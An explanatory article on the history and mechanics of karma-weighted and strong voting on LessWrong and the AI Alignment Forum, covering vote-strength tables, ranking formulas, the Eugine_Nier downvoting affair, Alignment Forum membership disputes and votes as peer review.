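# Karma-weighted voting and strong votes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

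## The two forums and why votes were made unequal

LessWrong is an online forum for long essays and argument about human reasoning, artificial intelligence and the philosophy around both. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 as an outgrowth of the group blog Overcoming Bias. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site that the LessWrong team opened in 2018 for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. On both sites, readers vote posts and comments up or down, which largely determines what other readers see first. Until 2017, every vote on LessWrong counted equally. Since the site's relaunch in 2017–18, a vote has counted for more when the voter's own writing has collected more votes.

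The number beside a post or comment is its score, the sum of the votes on it. User karma is a person's running total, built from the scores of everything they have posted. A single click casts a normal vote, worth 1 or 2 points. Holding the button down, or double-tapping it on a phone, casts a strong vote, worth 1 to 16 points. The number of points, called vote strength, depends on the voter's user karma. The Effective Altruism Forum, a separate site that runs LessWrong's software, uses the same scale. In a discussion there titled *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one established user reported that their normal vote was worth 2 points and their strong vote 8.

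These numbers mattered more than the "likes" on an ordinary website, because many of the people writing on LessWrong had no other system to certify their work. Someone working out a theory of AI alignment at home or at a small nonprofit lacked the journals, degrees and grants that a university researcher has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published its series *Embedded Agency* on the forum in 2018, partly as cartoons. One of the site's staff later called the series the best thing on the relaunched LessWrong, in the comments on *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (2021), an attack on the voting system by a user called Czynski. Oliver Habryka, who led the relaunch, compared the community he found in 2017 to a field of physics with no journals, no textbook publishers and one textbook about ten years old. He wanted good enough posts to enter a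 lasting canon, whoever had written them, and votes were to play a large part in selecting them.

### The old site empties

The first LessWrong ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code. Every vote moved a score by one point, no matter who cast it, but user karma already gave people some power. The site capped each person's downvotes at four times their user karma, so a prolific commenter could cast many. In 2014 one user estimated that about 2,500 user karma was enough to downvote every comment that three of the site's regulars had ever made. When the site needed people to delete spam, an administrator gave moderator powers to the ten users with the most karma.

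By the middle of the decade, LessWrong had much less content to vote on. *LessWrong 2.0*, a discussion on the old site about its future, reported that only seven users had earned more than 100 karma in the previous 30 days, and that 58 karma was enough for a place in the top fifteen. The best-known authors had left for their own blogs, most notably Scott Alexander's *Slate Star Codex*.

People disagreed about why LessWrong had declined. Some blamed the way posts were received, with criticism and downvotes but rarely thanks. Alexander listed at least seven causes, including a good deal of embarrassing writing and a failure to deal with trolls. Habryka thought that forums decay by default and that what mattered was who could have prevented it. Nobody had the authority, money and motivation at the same time. The old code made matters worse. By his account, adding link posts to the old site took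 three weeks of getting permissions and a hired contractor, while on the new code he could do it in an afternoon.

### Eugine Nier

The conduct of one user, Eugine_Nier, shaped the relaunch more than any other user's. For years, people on LessWrong had complained of logging in to find dozens of their old comments downvoted one after another, regardless of subject. In June 2014 a user called Jiro asked Trike, the company that maintained the site, to check the voting records. The records showed that Eugine_Nier had cast hundreds of downvotes against Jiro, covering more than half of everything Jiro had written.

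Kaj Sotala, one of the ten accidental moderators, then asked for the records of other users who had complained. Nier was by far the largest downvoter of six more people, and in one case had cast 26 times as many downvotes as the next person. When Sotala asked him to explain, Nier replied that the karma system was failing to keep out weak material and that he was "weeding" users who seemed to him insufficiently rational. In July Sotala banned him permanently because he considered this use of downvotes harassment.

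The ban stopped Nier from posting but not from voting, and he kept downvoting until Trike changed the code later that month. Several users thought Sotala should have taken away his downvotes and let him keep writing. One of them, shminux, had been a target of Nier's but recalled dozens of insightful comments by him. The same search found another user with a balance of 1,625 downvotes against a single person. Sotala only warned that user, and an apology followed.

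Nier came back as Azathoth123, Voiceofra, The_Lion and The_Lion2. Accounts that one person uses to pose as several people are called sockpuppets. In 2018, after the new LessWrong had replaced the old site, its moderators were still deleting around ten of his comments a week.

During an argument that year about whether to keep those deleted comments visible, one commenter wrote that the old LessWrong had been "killed, on purpose, by one troll with a vendetta". That claim is hard to sustain, because the star authors had their own reasons for leaving, and trolls were one entry on Alexander's list. Still, Nier certainly drove people away, or helped to. One target described growing reluctant to open the site at all, and another, daenerys, largely stopped posting, though she said she had also come to prefer Facebook for its tone. The affair did show that one determined person could distort scores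 across the whole site, and that the maintainers had almost no tools for noticing or undoing it.

### The first proposals

A user called army1987 had already suggested a form of unequal voting during the argument over the ban. He objected to adding up a person's scores into a total, and suggested that if the site had to rank people, they should rate one another directly and anonymously, with ratings from highly rated users counting for more. This is circular, because each user's rating depends on the ratings of the people who rated them. He named a standard solution, which is to use the leading eigenvector of the matrix of ratings.

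Seven years later, in the comments on *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, a different user wrote that he believed he had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong. He was embarrassed not to have foreseen the drawback Czynski described, that the system would lend extra authority to whatever well-known users approved of. The commenter was almost certainly John Maxwell, who linked to the post on his page of short notes that same March. Maxwell made his proposal in 2016, and he appears to have been the first to suggest that ordinary votes on posts should depend on the voter's karma. The 2014 suggestion concerned ratings of people.

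Maxwell was less concerned about trolls than about how little standing LessWrong gave good writers in return for their effort. He wanted somebody to build a new forum for Alexander's readers in which influence over votes and moderation grew with user karma. On Reddit, he complained, the right to vote rested on "possession of a warm body". A reader objected that one can admire a critic's post without wanting the critic to run the forum. Maxwell replied with the example of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had written a popular post criticising the community and held 3,689 user karma. Under Maxwell's scheme, Karnofsky would have about 1% of Yudkowsky's influence and 4% of Alexander's, which Maxwell in effect argued was too little to upset anyone.

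### What the relaunch team wanted

In 2017 Habryka and Ben Pace began working full-time on a new site. Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, oversaw the project part-time from MIRI. They had an $80,000 grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from a private donor. The two main defences against trolls in their first public plan were better tools for moderators and "eigenkarma", in which a vote's weight depends on how much trusted users trust the voter, much as Google's PageRank ranks a web page by the pages that link to it.

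Eigenkarma is attractive because a banned user could open twenty accounts in an evening and still gain almost no voting power, since nobody would trust those accounts. One early supporter thought the team should go further and root all trust in a few accounts named in the site's settings. He wrote that if this seemed unfair, the team should stop pursuing fairness, because anyone willing to make more accounts can easily exploit a forum that treats every account alike.

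Weighted voting would have helped against Nier's sockpuppets, but it would not have stopped his original offence and would probably have made it worse. The Eugine_Nier account belonged to an established user with plenty of karma. The cap on downvotes had let him cast so many because other people had liked his comments, and weighting would have made each of those downvotes bigger. The remedy for an abusive insider was the other half of the plan, the tools that let moderators see who had voted on what and set a user's past and future votes to zero. Much of the defence against sockpuppets also depended on these tools. When the automatic reversal of Nier's votes broke in 2018, about 80 of his votes stood until Habryka's team repaired it.

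By September 2017, when Habryka set out his strategy, he was presenting the karma system mainly as a way to separate good writing from bad. He argued that people with the most significant insights should have more power to shape a field, because someone who regularly produces real insights is also better at noticing other people's. He gave no data for this link, and at least one reader doubted it. The reader would gladly have given heavy votes to Carl Shulman, a researcher the community held in high regard, even if Shulman never commented, and could think of good commenters who would make bad moderators.

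One of Habryka's colleagues on the team doubted that eigenkarma was worth building. He wrote that having votes at all gives a forum a huge benefit and that simple weighting, such as ignoring voters with less than about 10 karma, adds a small one, but he thought there was not much left to gain after that. He expected user karma under a simple scheme to correlate with eigenkarma at above 0.8, and more likely above 0.95, with the differences mattering mostly for problem users, though nobody had run the comparison. He would have been much more optimistic about eigenkarma if it could be switched on with a button, but since it still had to be built, he preferred other features.

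Another reason, which the site's developers emphasized later, was stability. The 2017 plans relied chiefly on a large body of volunteer moderators with limited powers, the "Sunshine Regiment", to cope with newcomers. In 2023 the developer who had written the vote scale argued that on most of the internet, the people who turn up when something gets popular dominate the voting, so the top posts in a Reddit community often have little to do with its subject. He said weighting reduced that effect and thought it had helped on average, though it also had costs. The staff member who replied to Czynski in 2021 was blunter: "I want the people who've proven themselves to have more say." He also conceded that this was a strong bet on the existing culture being healthy.

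### Logarithms to base five

Eigenkarma remained an experiment. When the new site opened to the public in September 2017, it used what Habryka called "a very simple heuristic", which weighted each vote by the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma. Each extra point of vote strength therefore required five times as much karma, with 2 points at 25 karma, 3 at 125, 4 at 625, 5 at 3,125 and 6 at 15,625.

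The first weighted system favored high-karma users far less than Maxwell had in mind. Under it, Karnofsky's 3,689 karma gives a vote worth about 5.1 points, and a user with a hundred times as much karma gets about 8, so the system did not give the site's most famous author control of it.

The system's main problem was that it had only one size of vote. A user whose vote was worth 6 points had to cast all 6 or not vote. When a newcomer wrote a poor comment, one of the developers wanted to keep its score around zero, which he said would feel like "an awkward silence" rather than a slap in the face. But a single 6-point downvote took a comment from 1 to −5, the score at which the site collapsed comments. The team had also imported old posts with scores made up of one-point votes, and one user with a 5-point vote held off voting on them because a single vote would put a post's score out of line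 with those of its neighbours.

The developers considered letting people give any number of points up to their maximum, but decided that this would require too fine a judgement on every vote and move the system away from eigenkarma. In mid-2018 they split votes into normal and strong. In the version they tried on a test server, normal votes were worth 1 to 3 points and strong votes 1 to 15. Base-5 logarithms had proved too coarse for this scheme and other bases gave odd results, so the team "just picked some numbers that felt right", which happened to be close to a base-2 logarithm.

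The site automatically casts a vote for each author's own post or comment. At first this self-vote was a strong vote, which drew complaints almost immediately. One user pointed out that because most comments get few votes, a typical score now reflected who had written the comment more than what anyone else thought of it. In response, *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) made a normal vote the default.

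## How much one vote is worth and what a score does

LessWrong settled on a scale with sixteen steps for strong votes and two for normal votes. *Vote Strength*, a LessWrong reference page last edited in April 2024, lists them all, and LessWrong still gave the same figures in November 2025. The last column of the table below shows how much more karma each step requires than the one before.

| User karma | Normal vote | Strong vote | Extra karma for this step |
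|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 | 150 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 500 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 | 5,000 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 | 15,000 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 | 25,000 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 | 25,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 | 25,000 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 | 75,000 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 | 75,000 |
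| 500,000 | 2 | 16 | 250,000 |

A strong vote, which users cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point, the same as a normal vote, until the user reaches 10 karma. It rises to 5 points at 500 karma. Going from 15 points to 16 takes another 250,000 karma, 500 times as much as going from 1 to 5.

The most prolific writers therefore have a smaller advantage over ordinary regulars in voting power than in karma. A user with 500,000 karma has 500 times as much as one with 1,000, but their strong votes are worth 16 and 6 points respectively, and their normal votes are worth the same. The gap between veterans and newcomers is much wider, since it takes sixteen new users to cancel one strong vote from a user at the top of the scale.

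On a true logarithmic scale, each extra point would multiply the required karma by the same factor. The table comes close to this between 100 and 50,000 karma, where every step multiplies the requirement by 2 or 2.5. Above 50,000, the factor is between 1.3 and 1.75, except at the last step, which doubles the requirement. From 25,000 to 100,000 karma the scale is linear, and each extra point requires another 25,000.

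The first announcement described the scale as a base-2 logarithm, but a team member later called it a base-3 logarithm, heavily rounded to make it easier to explain. The scale partly fits both descriptions. Each step up takes roughly twice as much karma, as in base 2. But strong votes at 1,000 and 10,000 karma are worth 6 and 9 points, much closer to the base-3 values of 6.3 and 8.4 than to the base-2 values of 10 and 13.3.

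### How the scale changed

The team wanted a wide range partly because the first weighted system had given people strong votes too soon. During the 2018 test, one user found it odd that their vote was worth 5 points after a few months on the site, when veterans had 6 or 7. A developer replied that this was part of the reason for the new scale. He said that if strong votes stopped at about 5, the votes of people with 2,000 and 200,000 karma would differ little. He thought those who had contributed most to the site's ideas should have 10 to 15 points, and that he should have fewer because he only worked on the website and "didn't invent a new decision theory".

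People disagreed more about how much a normal vote should be worth. The same developer leaned towards 1 point for everybody, so that karma would matter only in strong votes, and at least one user wanted this too. Habryka thought it was important for people who had used the site for a while and understood its culture to count for more in normal votes as well. When the system went live in mid-2018, most long-term users had a normal vote of 2 points, and those with 25,000 karma had 3. In February 2020 the team lowered the maximum to 2.

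These changes made ordinary votes more equal across users but gave high-karma users more weight when they vote strongly. In early 2018, a user with 25,000 karma gave 6 points with every vote. Since 2020, a user with that much karma has given 2 points with a click and 10 with a strong vote, cast by holding the button down. Their influence now depends heavily on how often they cast strong votes, and one high-karma user said he almost never did.

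Little except inconvenience and good manners stops people from casting strong votes all the time. The team deliberately made strong votes slightly awkward to cast, hoping that people would save them for things they thought important. On phones they were harder to cast than the team intended, and one user found it almost impossible on an iPhone because the browser interpreted the double tap as a command to zoom.

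A critic objected that the team had drawn an unclear line and declined to enforce it, so people who ignored it would gain influence over those who held back. One developer said he would never punish anyone for overusing strong votes, because votes had to be independent judgements that nobody was obliged to justify. *LW Update 2018-07-01* mentioned a plan to weaken a person's strong votes the more they used them, but the published scale has no such reduction.

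That update also changed the self-vote only on comments, and posts still started with a strong self-vote. On the present scale, a comment opens at 1 or 2 points whoever wrote it. A post opens at 1 point if its author is a newcomer and at 13 if its author has 100,000 karma.

### Votes already cast

A vote keeps the weight it had when the voter cast it. Someone who upvoted a post as a newcomer in 2019 and has since earned 10,000 karma still contributes 1 point to that post. They would have to withdraw the vote and vote again to update its weight.

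After gaining karma, a LessWrong author can withdraw and recast their vote on their own old post, which raises the post's score slightly. This does not raise the author's own karma, so nobody can earn a stronger vote this way. A programmer who wrote code to estimate the size of people's self-votes noted recasting as a source of error.

In mid-2018 the LessWrong team planned to convert every old upvote into a normal vote at the voter's current strength, which was then 1 to 3 points, so that older posts would not look oddly unpopular beside new ones. It is unclear whether the team ever did this.

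The Effective Altruism Forum adopted weighted votes in late 2018 but apparently didn't reweight the votes already cast. In the discussion of *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, a user wrote that, as far as they knew, this had never been done, and pointed to old comments that still had, for example, 13 votes and a score of exactly 13.

If LessWrong did the same, the score on a post from 2012 can mix votes from four scales. The original readers gave one point each, and readers in the months after the relaunch gave up to about 6. Later votes followed the 2018 scale and then the slightly flatter 2020 scale. One user wanted the team to freeze the scores on everything imported from the old site. He feared that a few opinionated readers of the archive, with their heavily weighted votes, would gradually obscure the original readers' opinions.

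The team imported every user's karma total from the old site and kept the old formula for calculating it. A commenter on *LW Update 2018-07-01* complained that under this formula, an upvote on a post had been worth ten times as much to its author as an upvote on a comment. People who had written posts in LessWrong's early years therefore started with an advantage over people who had mostly commented, and the new system turned that advantage into stronger votes.

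### Five votes and a score of 5

Unequal votes make a score harder to interpret. A comment with 5 votes and a score of 5 may have received 1 point from each of five people, if everyone who voted mildly liked it. But a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where scores work in the same way, pointed out that one person might have given it 9 points while four others each took 1 away, in which case most voters disliked it. Or three people might have added 1, 2 and 10 points while two took away 1 and 7, in which case voters were sharply divided.

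One of the five votes is normally the author's own. If a newcomer's comment has a score of 5 and 1 point comes from its author, the other four votes must add up to 4. They could be four normal upvotes worth 1 point each, or a strong upvote worth 9 and three downvotes worth 5 in total. Authors automatically give their own posts a strong upvote, which is worth 9 points for someone with 10,000 karma. A post by that person can have 5 votes and a score of 5 even if the other four voters all downvoted it.

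Readers can hover over a score to see how many votes it includes, which helps them tell one strong vote from many normal ones, but they cannot see how many were upvotes. In 2018, two longtime users gave the developers opposite advice about this. Wei Dai wanted a full breakdown, because he could only get that information by repeatedly refreshing his profile page and watching how the numbers changed. Rob Bensinger preferred not to know, because often checking the percentage of downvotes on the old site had made him defensive and inclined to look out for enemies.

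The developers tried showing separate totals for each type of vote. One of them wrote in the comments on *LW Update 2018-07-01* that he immediately had a bad experience whenever he saw downvotes. He felt fine working out roughly the same information from the score and the number of votes, so the team kept only the total. When the Effective Altruism Forum user asked for a breakdown there, someone replied that the extra detail would also make votes slightly less anonymous.

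Strong votes had already weakened anonymity. If a comment's score suddenly falls by 12 during an argument between two people, and one of them is among the few users with a 12-point vote, the other can guess who cast it. One high-karma user said this made a powerful vote feel like a disadvantage, because he was reluctant to use it. A developer replied that he could in principle keep track of everyone's vote strength, but in the first two weeks he usually hadn't known who was voting on what.

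### How scores rank the front page

A post's score matters most in the first few days, when it determines how long the post stays near the top of the front page. LessWrong took its method from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. A developer summarized it in *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* (2024) as "More karma means more visibility, older means less visibility." A footnote to the same announcement gives the formula:

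ranking value = score / (age + b)^a

The constant b stops brand-new posts from having an enormous ranking value, and the exponent a sets how fast posts sink. The footnote doesn't give a value for either. On Hacker News, b is 2 hours and the exponent on age is 1.8, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013).

The exponent makes a large difference. If b is 2 hours and the exponent is 1, a 24-hour-old post needs 4.3 times the score of a 4-hour-old post to rank level with it. With the Hacker News exponent of 1.8, it needs 14 times the score.

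Because the ranking value is proportional to the score, a strong vote has the most effect on a post that few people have voted on. Ten points double the ranking value of a post with a score of 10 but raise the ranking value of a post with a score of 200 by only 5%. With the Hacker News constants, if the score of a 10-hour-old post doubled, its ranking value would return to its previous level when the post was almost 16 hours old.

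The self-vote gives established authors a similar head start. Hacker News subtracts one vote before it ranks a story, which in effect cancels the submitter's own, but LessWrong's published formula does not. Under that formula alone, a post that opens at 13 points starts with thirteen times the ranking value of one that opens at 1. If LessWrong used the Hacker News constants and nobody else voted, the first post would take about six hours to fall to the second's starting value.

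Ranking has always depended on more than the formula. *How Hacker News ranking really works* found that various penalties applied to 20% of front-page stories. LessWrong readers can raise or lower posts on a subject by adjusting its tag. The team introduced default settings that favor rationality and "World Modeling" when posts about AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else.

Moderators also influence which posts readers see. The *LessWrong FAQ* explains that they sort new posts into "Frontpage" posts, which should be broadly relevant and of lasting interest, and "Personal blogposts", which can be about anything. By default, the list of latest posts shows only Frontpage posts, however high a personal blogpost's score is. The moderators also choose an average of three posts a week to feature as "Curated" and send to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.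 A high score may draw their attention to a post but doesn't guarantee that they will choose it.

Since June 2024, the formula has determined only half of the posts that most logged-in users see on the frontpage. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* announced that the other half would come from a commercial recommendation system, which picks posts for each reader. The team had come to think that the formula kept everyone's attention on posts from the past week or two, even though much of the best writing on the site was years old.

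Votes have some effect on the recommended half too, but they are only one of three signals, alongside whether a reader clicked on a post and whether they scrolled to the comments. In the first trials, people who saw recommendations clicked 20–30% more often than the control group, but the system had achieved this by showing them the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. Votes did little to correct this, because people voted rarely and gave such posts at least as many votes as others. The developers got better results by making the system rotate its choices and take half of them from posts more than a year old, and they accepted the lower click rate that resulted.

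Anyone can switch back to the old list, which visitors without an account still saw by default in mid-2024. The front page also has a "Recent Discussion" section, which shows activity in chronological order regardless of score. In 2025 the team began testing a replacement for this section, which *LessWrong Feed* compared to the feeds on Twitter and Facebook.

### Comments and rate limits

Under a post, the comments with the highest scores normally come first. This favors people who comment early. A user in the discussion of the *LessWrong FAQ* argued that many readers look only at the top comments, so the early ones keep collecting votes while good late ones go unread. He suggested ranking comments by upvotes per view. Posts from before the site had threaded replies show their oldest comments first instead, because the conversations would make no sense in any other order.

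Low scores hide posts as well as comments. *LW Update 2018-07-01* added an option to hide posts scoring −10 or below from the daily list. A single 6-point downvote can still take a newcomer's comment from 1 point to −5. A voter now needs 1,000 karma to cast one, instead of 15,625, but has to hold the button down.

The site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post or comment, though the *LessWrong FAQ* does not give the thresholds. Moderators can also impose these limits manually, and they discussed using them in a post that LessWrong's *Site Meta* dates to April 2023. Anyone who opens a new account to escape a limit risks losing both accounts.

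### What user karma unlocks

Besides strengthening a user's votes, karma lets them moderate comments on their own posts. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, users need more than 50 karma to do this on their personal posts and more than 2,000 to do it on their frontpage posts. They can delete a comment, with or without a public notice, or remove a whole thread without leaving a trace on the page. They can also ban someone from commenting on one of their posts or on all of them. They must first choose a moderation style, ranging from "Easy Going" (deleting only obvious spam and trolling) to "Reign of Terror" (deleting whatever they find annoying or counterproductive).

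These powers made the developers uneasy about how people earned karma. In the discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01*, one of them observed that people upvote much more readily than they downvote, so anyone could "grind karma" by being active. He was happy for newcomers to feel rewarded, but he did not want them to gain control over the site that way. He worried especially about slightly clueless or uncharitable comments, which seemed too harmless to downvote individually but would make the site unpleasant in large numbers.

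He suggested letting a downvote count once against the comment's score but two or three times against its author's user karma. One user said she had almost not joined because the community seemed so cold, and objected that harsher downvotes would drive away more people like her. Another explained that he often downvoted good comments because their scores looked too high. He might see two comments that each deserved a score of 10, one already at 10 and the other at 18, and use a strong downvote to bring the second one down. Under the proposal, the first author would gain 9 karma and the second would have a net loss, although he thought their comments equally good. He proposed instead that a downvote count more heavily the lower the comment's score was at the time of the vote, and the developer conceded that this might be better.

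The *LessWrong FAQ* still describes user karma as a plain sum, without either adjustment. One number is therefore still used for several purposes. *Dynamic karma and static karma* called this "hugely broken" when the first weighted system was in use, and proposed one number to show whether a person's writing was worth reading and another to decide how much their vote should count.

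## Votes and karma on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a small board for highly technical work started around 2015. The LessWrong team announced a test version on July 10, 2018 and launched the finished site on October 29, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted had said they would not take part in an open online forum, because most are of such low quality. But the team also wanted to bring new people into the field, which was one of its core goals according to *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018). It decided to let only a few people write on the site, but made the site public and copied everything posted there to LessWrong, where anyone could comment and vote.

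The two sites share a database, so an Alignment Forum post is a LessWrong post with an additional score. Only people allowed to vote on Alignment Forum content can change that score. Raymond Arnold, one of the developers, wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) that a separate count would "more closely represent what technical researchers think". LessWrong shows both scores and marks the Alignment Forum one with the Greek letter omega. The Alignment Forum shows only its own score. Users also have two karma totals, and their LessWrong total includes what they earn from posts that appear on both sites.

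### One post, two scores

Suppose a graduate student with 300 user karma and no connection to the Alignment Forum publishes a post on LessWrong. The post starts at 4 points, the strength of the student's own strong vote, and other readers' votes raise it to 35. Visitors to the Alignment Forum cannot see it until a moderator promotes it, after which it appears there under the student's name.

A researcher with 6,000 user karma on LessWrong and 600 on the Alignment Forum strongly upvotes the post. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, a single vote by someone with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both scores. The LessWrong score rises by 8, to 43. The Alignment Forum score probably rises by only 5, the strength of a strong vote at 600 karma. Next, an essayist with 30,000 user karma but no voting rights on the Alignment Forum strongly upvotes the post. This raises the LessWrong score to 53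 but doesn't change the Alignment Forum score.

The figure of 5 assumes that Alignment Forum karma determines the strength of a vote there, on the same scale that LessWrong uses. The best evidence for this is a developer's remark at the launch that people could vote on Alignment Forum content "with your AF karma". If LessWrong karma had determined vote strength instead, the essayist could have had a 10-point vote there after a single promoted comment, which would have defeated much of the purpose of a separate count.

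*Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the Alignment Forum's guide for users, says that any member can promote other people's work, but a developer once said that members could move comments and only suggest posts, which eight named people could move. A member who replied to a LessWrong comment on the Alignment Forum automatically promoted that comment.

One of the eight said he promoted posts "pretty haphazardly" and was not sure he had ever promoted one he hadn't known about before it was published. An author who had seen only one of his posts promoted asked whether the moderators had read the others and rejected them. The developer thought it more likely that the moderators had been busy or had overlooked the others. A moderator acknowledged in the discussion of *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that for a while nobody was actively promoting anything. A missing Alignment Forum score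 was therefore weak evidence that researchers thought little of a post.

Since August 2021, authors have also been able to submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. Moderators promise to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject a submission. LessWrong publishes the piece in the meantime, and the moderators can consider its reception there, so LessWrong readers may help a post get accepted even though their votes don't count on the Alignment Forum.

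### Who can vote

During the 2018 test, an administrator could tag a good LessWrong comment as an Alignment Forum comment, which let its author vote there but not necessarily post. At the launch, a developer confirmed that anyone who had ever had a post or comment promoted could earn Alignment Forum karma and vote with it. The 50 to 100 full members could post without approval and promote other people's work.

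This division probably still holds. *Welcome & FAQ!* gives the same estimate of 50 to 100 members and lists posting and promoting as their special powers, without reserving voting for them. The *LessWrong FAQ*, which the team updated as recently as 2025, still refers to users "with the ability to vote on Alignment Forum content" and does not equate them with members. New members can also vote, even if nobody has promoted anything they wrote.

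The electorate was therefore larger than the membership. By August 2021, *Welcome & FAQ!* put the number of contributors at several hundred, and a developer said that year that most people with posts on the Alignment Forum were not members. If all these contributors could vote, there were several voters for every member. This electorate is still tiny compared with LessWrong's, where anyone with an account can vote.

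Administrators chose members, and members added more voters by promoting other people's writing, which gave the writers the right to vote. This resembles the version of eigenkarma in which all trust comes from a few chosen accounts, except that the right to vote is all or nothing and one promotion is enough to get it.

Some LessWrong users disliked the distinction from the start. One complained under the 2018 announcement that "only special moderator-approved people" got omegas and votes, and asked the team to at least hide this from everyone else. Another read the member list and thought it represented one school of thought much better than it represented the field. If he was right, the Alignment Forum score reflected what that school thought of a post, and researchers outside the school had reason to discount a low score.

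### The dispute over membership

In 2021 a doctoral student researching machine-learning interpretability published a complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied for membership three times over several months and received no reply. They had learned how people joined only because a co-author, Owen Shen, was already a member and knew a moderator. The usual way to join was to write on LessWrong and hope that the team noticed.

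The two had written a long survey of interpretability research, which Shen posted from his account. Because of a bug, only a post's primary author could answer comments, so the student could not. The student also objected to having to go through LessWrong, which many academics thought of as a site about rationality, and did not want the survey to appear only there.

A developer apologized and said that the application form only collected information for the next round of invitations. He said that being a member was "more similar to being a curator, instead of an author". Since members could promote anything, the team invited only people whose judgement it trusted, and working professionally on alignment was not enough. He compared membership to a place on a conference committee or a journal's editorial staff, which he thought was usually harder to get, through a process that was no more transparent.

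The student called this a "huge shift" in how they understood membership and wanted the site to state it clearly. They also asked whether their record would qualify. The developer said it did not yet, and the team would want either more highly relevant papers or excellent references. But he conceded that he and the other moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability, because much of that work appeared in ordinary computer science venues they did not follow closely.

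The comparison with a curator defends the voting system fairly well. A single promoted comment was enough to earn a vote, without joining the committee. The admission about interpretability is more damaging. If the moderators did not follow a branch of research, they were less likely to promote its authors, who were then less likely to have votes to raise the scores of similar work.

The moderators could not easily have published a precise standard for invitations. The one who handled them said that he would read a person's comments and ask himself, "would I reliably promote content like this?" He found it hard to say what made a comment helpful. He also approved people whose alignment work he already knew and admired, and some who had attended particular events, so personal acquaintance probably helped.

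### What a few strong votes can do

A small electorate makes each strong vote more important. Imagine two Alignment Forum posts published on the same morning, each of which ten people upvote. All ten give the first post a normal vote worth 1 point, for a score of 10. Eight do the same for the second post, but the other two have 1,000 Alignment Forum karma each and cast strong votes worth 6 points. The second post has a score of 20. If those two people had clicked once instead of holding the button down, it would have had 12. (These totals leave out the authors' own votes.)

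The same two strong votes usually matter less on LessWrong, where far more people can vote, because extra points lift a post less when its score is already high.

Readers of the Alignment Forum could not easily tell when a few strong votes had determined a post's position. *Vote counting bug* reports that the vote count shown on its author's Alignment Forum post was the count from LessWrong. A score of 20 might appear beside a count of 60 votes when only ten people had contributed to the score. The author wasn't sure whether the team had intended this, but he found the count less useful as a result.

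Front-page order may have mattered less on the Alignment Forum than on LessWrong, because there was less to read. The forum gained about two thousand posts in its first three years, or roughly two a day, so a conscientious researcher could look at every title. Scores probably had more influence on which posts people read years later. *Welcome & FAQ!* introduces newcomers to the forum by naming some of its top-voted posts and linking to a list of the highest-scoring posts of all time.

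### Votes as peer review

When the Alignment Forum opened, its team hoped it would provide faster and more comprehensive peer review than a journal could. The 2021 guide is a little more cautious, putting the term in quotation marks when it lists "distributed rating of quality (i.e. 'peer review')" among the advantages of a forum.

Forum users choose which posts to vote on, can vote after reading only the first paragraph, and don't have to give a reason. A downvote therefore gives the author no specific criticism to answer, and if a proof contains an error, it doesn't show where. At a journal, by contrast, an editor asks reviewers who know the subject to read the whole paper and write down what is wrong with it. The author responds or makes changes, and the editor decides whether to publish.

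Voters also use a different standard from reviewers, who mainly judge whether a paper is sound and whether it adds anything. The *LessWrong FAQ* asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, and people may want less of a subject without thinking a particular post is bad. Before the launch, the team asked the researchers it had invited how often they would like to see various kinds of writing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 34 who answered gave theoretical alignment research an average of 4.4 and typical forecasting work on advanced AI 2.2. On that evidence, an excellent forecast could easily score lower than an ordinary piece of theory.

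Comments can do much of what a reviewer's report does. By August 2021 the Alignment Forum had about nine thousand comments, or between four and five per post, including authors' own replies. *An Alignment Journal*, a 2026 plan for a peer-reviewed journal in the field, describes feedback on such forums as "extremely uneven and illegible". A few pieces attract deep scrutiny, but most do not get a careful expert review unless they are very popular. The plan attributes this partly to incentives, since universities regard such reviewing as informal and seldom reward experts for it.

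The forum has advantages over journals. Authors can publish at once and may get a reply from a leading researcher the same day. Anyone can read the criticism, and a post that the moderators turn down stays on LessWrong, where people can keep discussing it. Readers can change their votes if someone later finds a mistake, whereas a journal's decision to publish is hard to reverse.

The doctoral student who complained about membership had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. The developer replied that commenting on LessWrong was much easier than getting into a conference, particularly for someone outside a university. Both were probably right, since the student already knew how to write for conferences and an amateur would not.

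Promotion resembles a journal's process more than voting does, because a person with recognized expertise decides whether to admit a piece. But promotion did not require a written review. The developer told the student that giving feedback on every submission would occupy two or three people full-time. The one-sentence explanations that the team introduced in August 2021 were a substitute that took much less work.

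The Alignment Forum's developers knew that researchers wanted more than this. *Review AI Alignment posts* encouraged those who had asked for better review to try LessWrong's annual review on alignment posts from 2021 and called it a possible "test bed and bandaid". The founders of *An Alignment Journal* plan to go further by paying reviewers and crediting them by name. They also want reviewers to write an abstract for each paper, so that readers learn what an expert thought of it as well as whether it was accepted.

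## How far voting power was concentrated

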